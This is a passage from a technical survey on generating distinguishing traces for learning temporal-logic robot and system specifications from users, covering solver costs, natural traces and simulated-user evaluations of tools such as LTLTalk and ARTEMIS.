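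To measure how far apart two STL formulas are, Madsen and colleagues search for a signal that satisfies one and violates the other by as much as possible, which comes close to generating distinguishing traces. Their solver finished almost instantly, which they attribute to the absence of dynamics, so a search limited to what a robot can do would lose much of that speed. Their criterion also maximizes only the violation, so the trace may barely satisfy the other formula. If one formula requires a robot with a top speed of 2.5 m/s to reach a mark within 3 seconds and the other allows 5, the trace that best meets the criterion has the robot 5 metres short at 3 seconds and at the mark at exactly 5 seconds.

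*Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) defines a distance between formulas that considers only admissible trajectories, the continuous counterpart of restricting traces to an environment. But it compares robustness instead of verdicts. At 1.5 m/s, the robot can come within 2.5 metres of the mark by the longer deadline but only within 5.5 metres by the shorter one. The distance between the two formulas is therefore positive, even though no admissible trajectory satisfies one and violates the other.

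### Questions performed by physical robots

No published study appears to have run distinguishing traces from a SAT solver, an SMT solver or a model checker on a physical robot. LTLTalk shows animations, Mohammadinejad and colleagues worked in a simulated grid world, and Danas and colleagues planned a demonstration on a real robot as future work.

The parts for such a study exist. *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (2023) reports tests in which Spot, a four-legged robot, carried out LTL commands in two indoor spaces with eight landmarks each. A planner used a map to plan each path and aborted if no path could satisfy the formula. Since "A and not B" is also an LTL formula, the same planner could in principle plan a distinguishing trace for the robot to perform, but in these tests the robot only followed commands.

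The closest work is *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020), in which a robot asks people about ways to set a dinner table. The robot assigns a probability to each candidate formula and performs the task in the way whose probability of being acceptable is closest to 50%. In one example, a formula with probability 0.3 requires the plate to be placed before the bowl, and a formula with probability 0.7 requires only the bowl. Both forbid the fork. The robot places the bowl alone, which only the second formula accepts.

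This is a distinguishing trace, and the rule resembles ARTEMIS's search for balanced traces but uses probabilities instead of counts. The robot picks the outcome to ask about from the formulas alone, and only then learns a sequence of actions in the environment that leads to it. The rule does not guarantee that such a sequence exists, whereas a solver with an environment model would consider only outcomes the robot can reach.

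Twenty-seven people completed the study, 15 in person and 12 by video. Three more in-person participants could not finish because the robot's hardware failed. Each person who completed the study gave two demonstrations, judged three of the robot's attempts and then watched three test runs. The robot set the table correctly every time, but its most likely formula matched the intended one for only 16 of the 27 people. The robot plans its actions to satisfy many candidate formulas at once, so a correct table is weak evidence that it has found the right one.

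## Keeping traces short and simple

An environment model rules out impossible traces, but a possible trace can still be tedious to judge. Suppose a delivery robot moves for 40 steps through a warehouse of 200 parcels, and the display lists a dozen propositions at every step. The trace may separate two formulas, but few people would read it carefully. The length of the trace, the number of propositions displayed and the number of facts in the starting scene all add to the reader's work, and a tool can reduce each separately.

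### Turning effort into costs

An optimising solver can minimise a number as well as satisfy constraints, so each kind of effort needs a number:

- **Steps:** the trace length k, which the tool can raise from 1 or leave to the solver as a variable to minimise.
- **Propositions:** one extra variable per proposition, true if the proposition is true at any step. A soft constraint, with a cost of 1, asks for each of these variables to be false. The display can then omit every proposition that never becomes true.
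- **Starting facts:** a count of the variables that are true in the initial state.

In LTLTalk, Gavran and colleagues use Z3 to minimise the number of steps and the number of starting facts in a trace. In their second question about "take one red item", the tile has two red items, the fewest that can separate "one red item" from "every red item".

The count of true facts doesn't reflect some kinds of clutter. Each tile adds one true fact, whether it is dry, wet or a wall, so a board of 14 by 10 tiles always adds 140. Minimising the total removes unnecessary items, but it doesn't favour a plain floor over a random patchwork of wet and dry tiles.

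### When the costs conflict

A shorter trace may need a more crowded scene. Suppose a solver could choose among four traces, all of which separate the same two formulas:

| Trace | Steps | Starting facts |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | 2 | 9 |
| T2 | 3 | 4 |
| T3 | 5 | 3 |
| T4 | 5 | 4 |

A lexicographic order minimises one objective first and uses the other only to break ties. Minimising steps first selects T1, and minimising facts first selects T3. According to *Combining Objectives*, a page of Microsoft's Z3 guide, Z3 uses this order by default and gives priority to the objective declared first. Swapping the two declarations would therefore change which trace the user sees.

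One trace dominates another if it is at least as good on both costs and better on one. The Pareto front contains every trace that no other trace dominates, which here means T1, T2 and T3. T2 dominates T4 because it has as few facts and fewer steps. Gavran and colleagues word the definition more loosely, excluding a solution only if another is better on every cost, so T4 would stay on their front.

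T2 looks like the easiest of the four to judge, but neither lexicographic order finds it. The front includes it, but someone still has to choose a trace from the front, which can be long. *νZ* (Bjørner, Phan and Fleckenstein, 2015), which describes the part of Z3 that handles optimisation, gives an example with two non-negative integers that add up to 10. If the solver has to maximise both, all 11 solutions are on the front.

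Combining starting facts and steps into one total requires choosing a weight w, the number of steps that take as much work as one starting fact. T2 has the lowest total for any w between 0.2 and 2, so a rough guess at w would be good enough here.

### Why the first loop may not be the shortest

Raising k one step at a time guarantees a shortest finite trace. For an infinite trace, the length to minimise is the total number of steps in the prefix and the loop. Many model checkers report the first loop they find, which can be much longer than necessary.

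Traces can be longer than necessary partly because of the order in which model checkers search. Those that visit states one at a time typically search depth-first, following one path as far as it goes before trying another, so they may find a long loop even when a short one is nearby. Finding the shortest loop is NP-complete in general. The loop has to fulfil every "eventually" requirement that recurs forever, so the problem resembles planning the shortest round trip through several towns.

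The other reason traces can be longer than necessary is that a model checker often runs an automaton for the formula alongside the system, and the loop closes only when both return to an earlier state together. In an example from *Shortest Counterexamples for Symbolic Model Checking of LTL with Past* (Schuppan and Biere, 2005), with the names changed, the checker looks for a trace satisfying pickup ∧ X G deliver. The system's only possible behaviour is to pick up and deliver at every step, so the shortest description is ({pickup, deliver})^ω, of length 1. One common construction produces an automaton with two states, one for "pickup now, deliveries from the next step on" and one for "deliveries from now on". The automaton leaves the first state and never returns to it, so the checker reports {pickup, deliver};({pickup, deliver})^ω, which is the same behaviour with an unnecessary extra step.

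Schuppan and Biere call an automaton tight if it never lengthens a looping trace in this way. They prove that an automaton is tight exactly when, for every looping trace it accepts, it has a run that is in the same state at any two positions from which the rest of the trace is identical. An older construction by Clarke, Grumberg and Hamaguchi meets this condition for formulas built from X, F, G and U. Its states record which subformulas are true, and the truth of a subformula built from these operators depends only on the present and future.

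Temporal operators that refer to the past can make the automaton's counterexamples longer than necessary. "A delivery has already happened" can be false on the first pass through a loop and true on every later pass, so the automaton needs an extra pass before its state repeats. In one example, where a counter cycles through n values, the shortest counterexample takes about n steps, but the automaton closes its loop only after a number of steps that grows with n². Schuppan and Biere fix this with an automaton that keeps separate truth values for successive passes.

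Schuppan and Biere compared the model checker NuSMV's standard method with a search for the shortest loop. On one model, the search reduced the trace length from 37 steps to 16, but the time rose from under a second to 16 seconds. On another, it reduced the length from 344 steps to 99 and was also faster, taking 385 seconds instead of 1,533. A 99-step trace is still far too long to show anyone. Schuppan and Biere also concede that a shorter trace is not necessarily easier to understand, and that the trace with the shortest loop may not be the one in which the violation appears earliest.

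### Leaving out values that do not matter

SAT solvers usually give every variable a value, including variables that don't affect the result. Ravi and Somenzi's *Minimal Assignments for Bounded Model Checking* illustrates this with a puzzle in which four children cross a bridge at night, at most two at a time, with one flashlight. The model checker's solution lists which children are selected to cross next at every minute, although the selection matters only when nobody is on the bridge.

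One way to simplify a trace is to drop every value that isn't needed to satisfy the SAT formula. Ravi and Somenzi found that this removed only 2–7% of the variables, because of the auxiliary variables in the encoding. For example, p ∨ ¬p is true whatever the value of p. But if the encoding has an auxiliary variable for ¬p, some clauses require that variable and p to have opposite values, so p must keep its value to satisfy those clauses.

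Their own method leaves out one input or starting value at a time and uses the solver to search for a case in which the remaining values allow a different outcome. If there is none, the value is irrelevant and the method drops it permanently. Together with a faster first pass, this removed an average of 71% of the input and starting values across 15 examples. However, the method needs one solver call per value. It took 39 minutes for the longest trace, which had 61 steps, although the solver had found the trace itself in 27 seconds.

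For a distinguishing trace, the outcome to preserve is that one formula accepts and the other rejects. Take {pickup};{pickup};{deliver}, which satisfies A = G(pickup → F deliver) and violates B = G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)). Four of its six values are necessary:

| Step | *pickup* | *deliver* |
|---|---|---|
| first | true | either |
| second | true | false |
| third | either | true |

The first three necessary values violate B, and the delivery at the third step satisfies A.

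Blanking out the other two values would be risky, because the user may want neither A nor B. Suppose the user wants G(pickup → F X deliver), which requires a strictly later delivery after every pickup. That formula accepts the original trace but rejects it if the robot also picks something up at the third step, so the user's answer depends on a hidden value. A learner with many candidates should hide a value only if no remaining candidate's verdict depends on it, or print it in grey instead of deleting it.

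Reduced traces can also have gaps that the reader must fill in. Ravi and Somenzi describe a reduced trace that records that two signals are equal but doesn't give the value of either.

### Splitting the requirement into fragments

ARTEMIS reduces the number of variables before it generates any traces. A language model translates the English requirement into FRETish, a restricted form of English in which every complete sentence has exactly one meaning in LTL. It also divides the requirement into a tree of fragments, each with its own candidates. Mendoza and colleagues use an autopilot requirement from Lockheed Martin as their main example:

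| Fragment | Candidates |
|---|---|
| scope: when the rule applies | "while !standby & support & !fail" |
| condition: "Exceeding sensor limits" | "upon limit", "whenever limit" |
| response: "shall latch an autopilot pullup" | nine, including "immediately pullup" and "at next point pullup" |

"Upon" triggers the response when the limit is first exceeded, and "whenever" triggers it at every step where the limit is exceeded. The fragments combine into up to 18 complete requirements with five variables, but a question about the response shows only *pullup*.

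Such a question needs a formula for the fragment. FRETish does not provide one, because "at next point pullup" has no meaning until the preceding point is specified. ARTEMIS therefore searches for a proxy, a formula that uses only the fragment's variables and stands in for the complete requirement.

Mendoza and colleagues work through a simplified version with only *fail*, *limit* and *pullup*. One complete specification is

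G((¬fail ∧ limit) → X pullup).

The variables outside the fragment are then fixed, with *fail* false throughout and *limit* true only at the first step. The implication holds automatically at every later step, and at the first step it requires a pull-up at the second. The formula therefore reduces to X pullup, the proxy for "at next point pullup". The same substitution reduces "immediately pullup" to *pullup*. It also makes "upon" and "whenever" equivalent, because the limit is exceeded only once.

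The fixed values are called a witness. In general, let Φ_ij be the complete specification that combines option i for the rest of the requirement with candidate j for the fragment. For every i there must be a witness w_i such that, for every j,

w_i → (proxy_j ↔ Φ_ij).

Because the same proxy_j has to work for every i, one answer can count for the whole requirement. Suppose the user rejects {};{pullup};({})^ω, which satisfies X pullup. Adding the witness gives {limit};{pullup};({})^ω, a complete trace that satisfies "at next point pullup" whether the condition is "upon" or "whenever". If the user would reject that trace too, every specification containing "at next point pullup" is wrong, and ARTEMIS can delete them all.

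The condition guarantees valid answers but not useful questions. If the limit is never exceeded in the witness, every complete specification is true whatever *pullup* does. The formula "true" would then qualify as the proxy for all nine responses, and no trace could separate them, so a useful search has to find proxies that differ.

Mendoza and colleagues say that a proxy fails to exist only when the complete specifications containing a fragment have no behaviour in common over that fragment's variables. For example, if one reading of a sentence always required a pull-up and another always prohibited it, no single formula could stand in for both. They found no such case in their evaluation. ARTEMIS computes the proxies once for each template, which took 134 seconds for all of FRETish, and then fills in the variable names.

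Once the response is settled, ARTEMIS can replace it with one proposition, here called *responds*, when comparing candidate conditions. The trace {limit, responds};{limit};({})^ω then separates "upon limit" from "whenever limit", because the limit is exceeded for two steps and the required response follows only the first.

If several responses are still possible, *responds* may be true only where all their proxies hold and false only where all of them fail. For example, if both "immediately" and "at next point" are possible, *responds* must equal *pullup* at the current step and also at the next one, so neither can ever change. Such a trace cannot separate "upon" from "whenever", which is a reason to settle the response first. If no trace can satisfy this restriction, ARTEMIS goes back to showing the response's own variables.

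Splitting a specification into fragments does little to reduce the number of questions. With N fragments and K candidates for each, perfect halving takes about N log₂ K questions, the same as halving all K^N complete specifications. But the questions are simpler for the user, and the solver has far fewer candidates to compare at a time.

### Judging a fragment without its context

A fragment may leave out information a person needs to judge it. Suppose an engineer wants an immediate pull-up and sees {};{pullup};({})^ω, where nothing happens at the first step and the aircraft pulls up at the second. If the engineer assumes that the sensor limit was exceeded at the second step, the trace looks right. But ARTEMIS interprets the trace as if the limit was exceeded at the first step, so it treats the engineer's approval as evidence for a delay and deletes the correct candidate, "immediately pullup".

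As a safeguard, Mendoza and colleagues have users approve the decomposition tree before they see any traces. Users confirm that the fragments together preserve all the information in the requirement, and that each fragment could plausibly be a scope, a condition or a response. One rejected tree omitted the clause about the pilot not being in control. Another had a fragment beginning "and the system", which fits none of FRETish's fields. Users can ask for a new tree or correct a fragment by hand. Mendoza and colleagues regard this check as ordinary reading comprehension, and no tree in their evaluation had more than three fragments.

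This check catches missing or garbled text, but it would not catch the engineer's mistake, because the decomposition in that example is correct. The missing information is the witness, which ARTEMIS has already computed. A caption such as "the limit is exceeded at the first step only" would supply it, though it would add a line to read. Mendoza and colleagues evaluated ARTEMIS with a simulated user, which cannot misread the context, so their results do not measure how often people would make this mistake.

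## Why solvers return odd traces, and ways to make them natural

The one-step trace {pickup, deliver} separates the delivery robot's two formulas, A = G(pickup → F deliver) and B = G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)). No other separating trace is shorter or has fewer true propositions, but this one is odd to ask about. Most owners picture a robot that collects an object in one place and delivers it in another. They have no view on a robot that does both at once, so their verdict may mislead the learner.

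### Where the oddness comes from

A solver stops at the first assignment that satisfies its constraints. The condition (A ∧ ¬B) ∨ (¬A ∧ B) doesn't specify what robots usually do, so an ordinary trace and a bizarre one are equally good solutions. The candidates normally come from the same demonstration or sentence, so they agree on the behaviour it describes and differ mainly on unusual behaviour, which makes a bizarre trace more likely.

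Minimising the length makes this worse. If two events may share a step, putting them together saves a step. Ending the trace early also helps to violate a formula, since anything of the form X φ fails at the last step. The trace {pickup, deliver} does both. Counting every trace that separates A from B shows how common the corner case is:

| Steps | Traces that separate A from B | Without a simultaneous pickup and delivery |
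|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 23 | 1 |
| 4 | 103 | 7 |

Values that don't affect the result can make a trace odder. In the only ordinary three-step trace, {pickup};{pickup};{deliver}, the values of *deliver* at the first step and *pickup* at the third are free. A solver that sets free variables to false returns the trace as written. One that sets them to true could return {pickup, deliver};{pickup};{pickup, deliver}, which is equally correct but much harder to understand.

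Solvers differ in these defaults. In *Minimum true variables*, a 2017 thread on the mailing list of the SAT solver MiniSat, a user noticed that very few variables came out true. Michael Tautschnig replied that MiniSat tries false the first time it decides on a variable. A copy of MiniSat's code in LLVM's archive has the same default, but it can also be set to try true, a random value or a value the user chooses. The default doesn't make every variable false, because the clauses determine many of the values. For example, if the solver sets the auxiliary variable for ¬pickup to false, *pickup* becomes true.

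Other solvers are harder to predict. Debian's manual for CryptoMiniSat lists true, false, random and "auto" as options for which value to try first, with "auto" as the default. CaDiCaL has a setting for the initial value but also reuses values a variable had earlier in the search, according to its source code in docs.rs' *rustsat-cadical 0.7.5*. Z3, the solver behind LTLTalk, has a similar cache of earlier values, and Libre-Chip's copy of its settings shows a "sticky" version switched on by default. An irrelevant pickup in the finished trace may therefore be left over from an attempt the solver abandoned.

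Macedo, Cunha and Guimarães, in *Exploring Scenario Exploration* (2015), describe how this affects users of Alloy, the modelling language that Danas and colleagues used for their robot. Their example is a model of family trees with two men and two women. Successive solutions have little in common, and their order is unpredictable. The model mistakenly allows siblings to marry, but a user might have to click through many family trees before seeing one in which siblings are married.

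### Rules and weights

The simplest remedy is a hard rule. To exclude simultaneous events, the tool adds N = G ¬(pickup ∧ deliver) and searches for a trace that satisfies

((A ∧ ¬B) ∨ (¬A ∧ B)) ∧ N.

The shortest solution is now {pickup};{pickup};{deliver}. N excludes steps with both a pickup and a delivery only because they would make the question strange, whereas in an environment model the same rule would mean that the robot cannot do both at once. A failed search under N therefore does not show that two formulas are equivalent. For example, C = G(pickup → F X deliver) requires a strictly later delivery. It disagrees with A only on traces where the last delivery shares its step with a pickup, and N excludes all of these. If a search with N fails, a tool should search again without it before dropping either formula.

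Soft constraints avoid this problem because the solver may break them at a cost. A natural choice is to make a step more expensive the less likely it is. If p(s) is the probability of a step s, its cost is −log₂ p(s), and the solver minimises the sum

cost(s₁) + cost(s₂) + … + cost(s_k).

Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the solution with the lowest total weight is the most probable trace that separates the formulas. For each step in the trace, the encoding has one soft constraint per step type, which requires that the step not be of that type. Every step violates exactly one of these constraints and adds its weight to the total.

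Suppose the robot's logs give roughly these probabilities:

| Step | Probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| {} | 1/2 | 1 |
| {pickup} | 1/4 | 2 |
| {deliver} | just under 1/4 | 2 |
| {pickup, deliver} | 1/1,024 | 10 |

The shortest distinguishing trace, {pickup, deliver}, costs 10. The three-step trace {pickup};{pickup};{deliver} costs 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, so the solver returns it instead. No other trace can cost less, because separating A from B without a simultaneous step takes at least two pickups and a delivery. A fuller model would also include the chance that a trace ends after each step. If stopping and continuing are equally likely, every step costs 1 more, and the three-step trace still costs less than the one-step trace, 9 compared with 11. Without that addition, the one-step trace would cost less only if more than 1 in 64 steps were simultaneous.

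This calculation treats steps as independent. A better one would use the probability of each step given the previous step, with soft constraints on pairs of consecutive steps.

Even with good probabilities, the most probable trace may not look typical. This robot is idle half the time, so it would usually pause somewhere between two pickups and a delivery. But each pause adds 1 to the total that the solver minimizes, so the solver leaves them all out.

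Danas and colleagues instead use soft constraints to make a trace violate as many rival formulas as possible. Combining the two uses would require deciding which takes priority. If violating one more rival has weight 10 and avoiding an odd step has weight 8, the solver will include an odd step to violate another rival.

### Staying close to a demonstration

Probabilities require data, but a learner often has one trace that is certainly natural, the user's own demonstration. It can look for the distinguishing trace that changes the fewest facts in it. If d is the demonstration and t is another trace of the same length, the distance between them is

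|t₁ △ d₁| + |t₂ △ d₂| + … + |t_k △ d_k|,

where t_i △ d_i contains the propositions that are true at step i in exactly one of the two traces.

The general method comes from *Target Oriented Relational Model Finding* (Cunha, Macedo and Guimarães, 2014), which extends Kodkod, Alloy's compiler, to find the solution nearest to a given target, mainly to repair faulty data and software models with as few changes as possible. Each possible fact gets a soft constraint that it be true if it is in the target and false otherwise. The real requirements remain hard constraints. For a distinguishing trace, the hard constraint would be that exactly one of the two formulas accepts it.

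Suppose the owner demonstrates {pickup};{deliver};{pickup};{deliver}, which both A and B accept. Three traces separate the formulas with a single change:

| Nearest traces | Change |
|---|---|
| {pickup};{};{pickup};{deliver} | the first delivery is missing |
| {pickup};{pickup, deliver};{pickup};{deliver} | an extra pickup during the first delivery |
| {pickup};{deliver};{pickup};{pickup, deliver} | an extra pickup during the last delivery |

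The trace with the missing delivery is a good one to ask the owner about, because the owner can compare it directly with the demonstration. The other two traces bring back the corner case, so closeness alone does not guarantee a natural trace. Macedo and colleagues' version gives each relation its own weight. If changing a pickup has weight 2 and changing a delivery has weight 1, only the trace with the missing delivery is nearest. They concede that users may find it hard to see how the weights affect the order of solutions.

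Counting changes step by step also exaggerates delays. If the robot pauses for one step after its first pickup and then continues as demonstrated, every event after the pause happens one step later. The resulting trace differs in six facts from the demonstration with an idle step added at the end, although a person would call the change one short delay.

Cunha and colleagues tried two ways of finding the nearest solution. The first allows no changes, then one change, then two, until the solver succeeds. The second gives all the soft constraints to a MaxSAT solver, which satisfies as many of them as it can. On a problem with 100 nodes to colour and ten changes to make, MaxSAT was 5.8 times as fast as the first method and took about 17 seconds. But on a second problem, the same MaxSAT solver failed on most versions that needed any changes. The first method was more reliable and did better when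 few changes were needed. It is probably the better choice for distinguishing traces, which often need only one or two.

### Minimal and maximal scenarios

Alloy-style tools have tackled the related problem of what to show first when a specification has thousands of solutions. In *Aluminum*, Nelson, Saghafi and colleagues (2013) modified Alloy to present only minimal scenarios, which contain nothing unnecessary. Users can add facts to a scenario and backtrack, and the tool can determine which additions are consistent. Nelson and colleagues report that the extra computation is small.

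"Minimal" can mean two things. In Aluminum, a scenario is minimal if removing any fact would break a constraint. Macedo and colleagues also define a stricter version, which requires the fewest facts overall and so depends on how the model records information. In their family example, everyone must be related to somebody. A marriage takes two facts, one for each spouse, while parenthood takes one. The family trees with the fewest facts therefore contain only parents and children, whereas Aluminum's definition also allows marriages.

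For the robot, four of the three-step traces that separate A from B are minimal in Aluminum's sense. Three are corner cases with a single simultaneous pickup and delivery, at the first, second or third step. The other is the ordinary trace {pickup};{pickup};{deliver}. Minimising the number of facts yields only the corner cases, because they have two facts each and the ordinary trace has three. A tool can list all four with Macedo and colleagues' procedure, which forbids every scenario that contains the solution just found and then minimises again. This procedure returns the ordinary trace fourth.

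A maximal scenario contains as many facts as possible. In the family example, it immediately shows the married siblings. In the robot example, it makes a poor question because the maximal three-step trace has a pickup and a delivery at every step. A accepts this trace, and B rejects it only because of the pickup at the end.

Later tools offer users more control. *AlloyMax* (2021) lets them ask Alloy for an optimal solution instead of an arbitrary one, and Sullivan's *HawkEye* lets them guide the order in which scenarios appear. A single scenario shows only what is possible, so *The Power of "Why" and "Why Not"* (Nelson, Danas and colleagues, 2017) adds information about which parts of a scenario are necessary.

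An optimiser can also return odd results because of how the problem is encoded. The documentation of Forge, a modelling language similar to Alloy, gives an example that minimises the total weight of the edges in a graph. By default, Forge's integers run from −8 to 7. The solver may return one edge of weight −8, but it may also return three, because their total, −24, is out of range and wraps round to −8.

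### Random solutions and recorded runs

Instead of optimising, a tool can choose at random among the traces that separate two formulas. Randomising a solver's default values does not make all solutions equally likely, because the clauses still determine many of the values. Near-uniform samplers typically add random parity constraints, each requiring an odd (or even) number of variables in a random subset to be true. Each constraint removes about half of the solutions. When only a handful remain, the sampler lists them and picks one.

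Uniform sampling would hardly help with A and B. Of the 23 three-step traces that separate them, 22 contain a simultaneous pickup and delivery, so the sampler would return one of those about 96% of the time. Sampling in proportion to the probabilities in the earlier example would instead return the ordinary trace about 90% of the time. This improvement comes from the probabilities rather than the randomness. The one advantage of random choice over minimising cost is that longer traces would include realistic pauses.

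The tool can take traces from the robot's logs, which requires neither a solver nor a probability model. It evaluates both formulas on every logged run and shows the user one on which they disagree. Such a trace is certainly feasible, and the robot's owner may remember it. But if the formulas disagree on a fraction ε of runs, a log of n independent runs contains at least one that tells them apart with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^n, which is small when disagreement is rare.

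Learners that ask about temporal formulas have used only some of these remedies. LTLTalk and Roy and Huang's learner apply hard rules through their environment models, which exclude impossible traces but still allow unlikely ones. LTLTalk has a demonstration available, but it isn't designed to keep its questions close to that demonstration. Gavran and colleagues alter the demonstration for another purpose. When a user picks up two items at once, Gavran and colleagues replace that action with picking up one and assume, without asking, that the user would reject the result. Mohammadinejad and colleagues come closer to asking about traces near the user's demonstration, since they use delayed versions of it.

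Roy and Huang's learner can also start with the rivals that disagree with its hypothesis on the largest number of random traces. This favours differences that come up often, but the learner still shows a shortest distinguishing trace for each rival.

The software for nearest-trace search over temporal formulas is not quite ready either. Macedo, Brunel and colleagues extended Kodkod with LTL in *Pardinus*, and Forge uses a modified version of Pardinus that can search for the solution nearest to a target. But Forge's developers describe this feature as experimental in the documentation and warn against using it in the temporal version of the language.

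### When only an odd trace will do

Sometimes no natural trace separates two formulas. For example, every trace that separates A from C contains a simultaneous pickup and delivery. Weights cannot remove this coincidence, but they can make the rest of the trace as ordinary as possible.

The rare case may also be the most important one. Consider the mine pump that Carvalho and colleagues used to test solvers, which must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane. Two readings of the first requirement are:

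- P = G(high_water → pump)
- Q = G((high_water ∧ ¬methane) → pump)

P and Q differ only when high water and methane occur together and the pump is off. The logs may not contain this case, a ranking by probability would put it last, and a hard rule against unlikely combinations would exclude it. If a tool then treated P and Q as equivalent and kept P, the pump would run in methane and could cause an explosion, so an engineer would want to be asked about this case.

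A tool should therefore prefer natural traces among those that distinguish the candidates, but still ask the user when only unnatural ones are available. It can show the most ordinary trace it finds and label it if it is unusual, so that the user does not mistake it for a glitch. Whether a difference is rare enough to ignore depends on how much harm the wrong formula could do, which is not part of the solver's input.

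Roy and Huang's certification experiment shows that random behaviour can easily miss a real difference. To get wrong hypotheses, they used runs in which the learner compared its hypothesis with only three rivals per round and stopped when none of them led to a question. These runs produced 44 wrong formulas on unrestricted traces and 135 in the simulated environments. They then tested each final formula on fresh random traces.

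On unrestricted traces, with an average of five steps and every combination of propositions equally likely, 30 tests exposed 38 of the 44 errors and 60 tests exposed all of them. In the environments, where the robot took an average of ten random actions, 60 tests exposed only 3 of the 135. Even 300 tests exposed only 21:

| Environment | Wrong hypotheses | Exposed within 300 tests |
|---|---|---|
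| DoorKey | 15 | 15 |
| Office world | 105 | 6 |
| Taxi | 15 | 0 |

The hypotheses that escaped detection disagreed with the target on at most 0.2% of 20,000 random runs. At a 0.2% disagreement rate, 60 random tests have an 11% chance of exposing the error, and 300 have a 45% chance. Reaching 95% takes about 1,500 tests, far more than any user would judge. Deliberately searching for disagreements by comparing the hypothesis with every rival succeeded in all 80 environment runs, and took on average only 1.8 to 3.8 more questions than the three-rival rule.

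A disagreement that appears in 0.2% of random runs may still be common in use. Office world has 12 by 9 tiles, so a robot that moves at random for about ten steps will seldom fetch coffee and then reach the office, but a working robot might do so all day. Some differences in these environments also take many steps to appear. When Roy and Huang gave the learner false hints, only traces of 14 to 26 steps could refute them. Logs of purposeful work would probably expose many of the errors sooner than random actions did. They would be less useful for prohibitions, because a robot that already behaves well rarely does what the rules forbid.

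## Experiments with simulated users

A researcher who wants to know how many questions a session takes needs somebody to answer them. Three studies of distinguishing traces for temporal formulas used a simulated user, which evaluates a known target formula on each trace and answers accordingly. Simulated users are cheap and never make mistakes, so Roy and Huang could afford 5,540 runs. The studies differ greatly in what the learner knows at the start and in how many candidates it considers:

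| | LTLTalk | ARTEMIS | Roy and Huang's learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 10 robot tasks | 218 engineering requirements | 36 formulas |
| Starting information | a sentence and a demonstration | a sentence | ten labelled random traces |
| Candidates | 5 | up to several hundred | up to 5.1 million |
| Questions | 2.4 on average | at most 11 | 6.2 on average after the first ten traces, if any trace is allowed |

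### LTLTalk: five candidates at a time

Gavran and colleagues tested LTLTalk on ten tasks, such as "reach (4,1), but remain dry in the process", in its world of coloured tiles. For each task, the solver produced five candidates with at most four distinct subformulas each. The solver can return different candidates on different runs, so the researchers ran every task five times.

LTLTalk recovered the target in 38 of the 50 runs, with an average of 2.4 questions and 9.6 seconds of waiting. Before any questions, it ranked the target first in only 15 runs, so the questions more than doubled its success rate. They could hardly have raised it further, because the target was among the five candidates in only 38 runs.

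Ten of the 12 failures came from two tasks whose targets have five distinct subformulas, one more than the limit. The simulated user answered about two or three questions per run on these tasks, and each session ended with a wrong formula. Raising the limit to five solved one of the tasks. For the other, "get one item from (1, 2) and one from (3, 1)", LTLTalk returned a formula that also required the robot to collect the items in that order. This formula is shorter than the target and fits the demonstration. With a second demonstration, LTLTalk found the target.

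Most of the waiting time was spent building the constraints for the first set of candidates in Python. Solving them took less than a second on average. Preparing the distinguishing worlds in advance would have removed the waits between questions and let the tool choose which question to ask first. Gavran and colleagues kept generating one question at a time because of the 70-second wait for the first candidates.

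### ARTEMIS: hundreds of readings of one requirement

Mendoza and colleagues used 218 real requirements. Of these, 121 describe a medical ventilator and 46 describe robots that work with people in the nuclear industry. The rest cover aviation, an indoor positioning system and other fields. Each requirement had between 1 and 64 formulas that experts considered plausible. The simulated user judged every trace by one of these formulas.

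A language model generated up to 1,000 candidates for each requirement, stopping when it produced a plausible one. It produced none for 31 requirements, or 14%. Mendoza and colleagues then added the experts' formulas to the candidates so that every session could succeed. The results therefore measure how quickly a user can find the right formula on a list, but not how often the language model generates it.

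The experiments compared ARTEMIS with LTLTalk's method, which repeatedly distinguishes between the two most likely candidates. Both methods received the same candidates, but ARTEMIS also split them into fragments.

| | LTLTalk's method | ARTEMIS |
|---|---|---|
| Most traces for one requirement | 93 | 11 |
| Average trace length | 2.61 steps | 3.1 steps |
| Longest trace | 20 steps | 19 steps |
| Average time to generate traces | 7.1 seconds | 18.9 seconds |
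| Longest time | 273 seconds | 2,437 seconds |

ARTEMIS needed 1.74 times fewer traces on average, and 2.52 times fewer for requirements with more than ten candidates. Its traces had 3.33 variables on average, 1.4 times fewer than those of LTLTalk's method, but were slightly longer. These trace counts exclude the user's check of the decomposition tree, which Mendoza and colleagues consider negligible work.

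The longest run took 2,437 seconds (about 41 minutes), and few engineers would wait that long in the middle of a session. Searching smaller groups of candidates would be faster, but the user might then have to judge more traces.

Both methods could generate traces of at most 20 steps. Mendoza and colleagues argue that few specifications need longer ones, because the average length was below four. But that average covers only the traces the methods found, and the longest trace from LTLTalk's method had 20 steps. Some pairs of formulas that seemed equivalent may therefore differ only on longer traces.

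### Roy and Huang: every small formula as a candidate

Roy and Huang tested 20 targets on unrestricted traces with three propositions, and 16 targets in the simulated worlds Office, Taxi and DoorKey. They ran each version of the learner with five random seeds per target, for a total of 100 runs on unrestricted traces and 80 in the simulated worlds. The learner labelled ten random traces and then searched all formulas up to one size larger than the target. A real user could not supply this size limit, and Roy and Huang acknowledge the assumption as a limitation.

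When the learner compared its hypothesis with every rival, all 180 runs succeeded, whichever of four orders it used for the rivals. This follows from their theorem, since the target was always among the candidates and the answers were always correct. The number of labelled traces used is more informative. With the smallest rivals first, the learner averaged 16.2 traces in unrestricted runs and 12.5 in environments, or 6.2 and 2.5 beyond the initial ten.

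The figure of 2.5 is probably too low. Some environment runs used only five labelled traces, fewer than the ten they were supposed to start with, probably because random actions often produced duplicate traces, which the learner counted only once. If so, these runs started with fewer than ten different traces, and the learner chose more than 2.5 questions on average.

The number of labelled traces grew slowly with the number of candidates. In unrestricted runs, the averages were:

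| Size of target | Formulas generated | log₂ of that number | Labelled traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 10.0 | 11.4 |
| 5 | 55,800 | 15.8 | 15.7 |
| 6 | 536,000 | 19.0 | 18.6 |
| 7 | 3,944,000 | 21.9 | 20.9 |

For targets of size 5 or more, the learner needed about as many labels as it would take to narrow the set of generated formulas to one by repeatedly halving it. This match is partly a coincidence, because many of the formulas are equivalent and the learner does not have to tell them apart. Still, going from size 5 to size 7 multiplied the number of formulas by about 70, and the learner needed only five more labelled traces.

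### Stopping after three rivals

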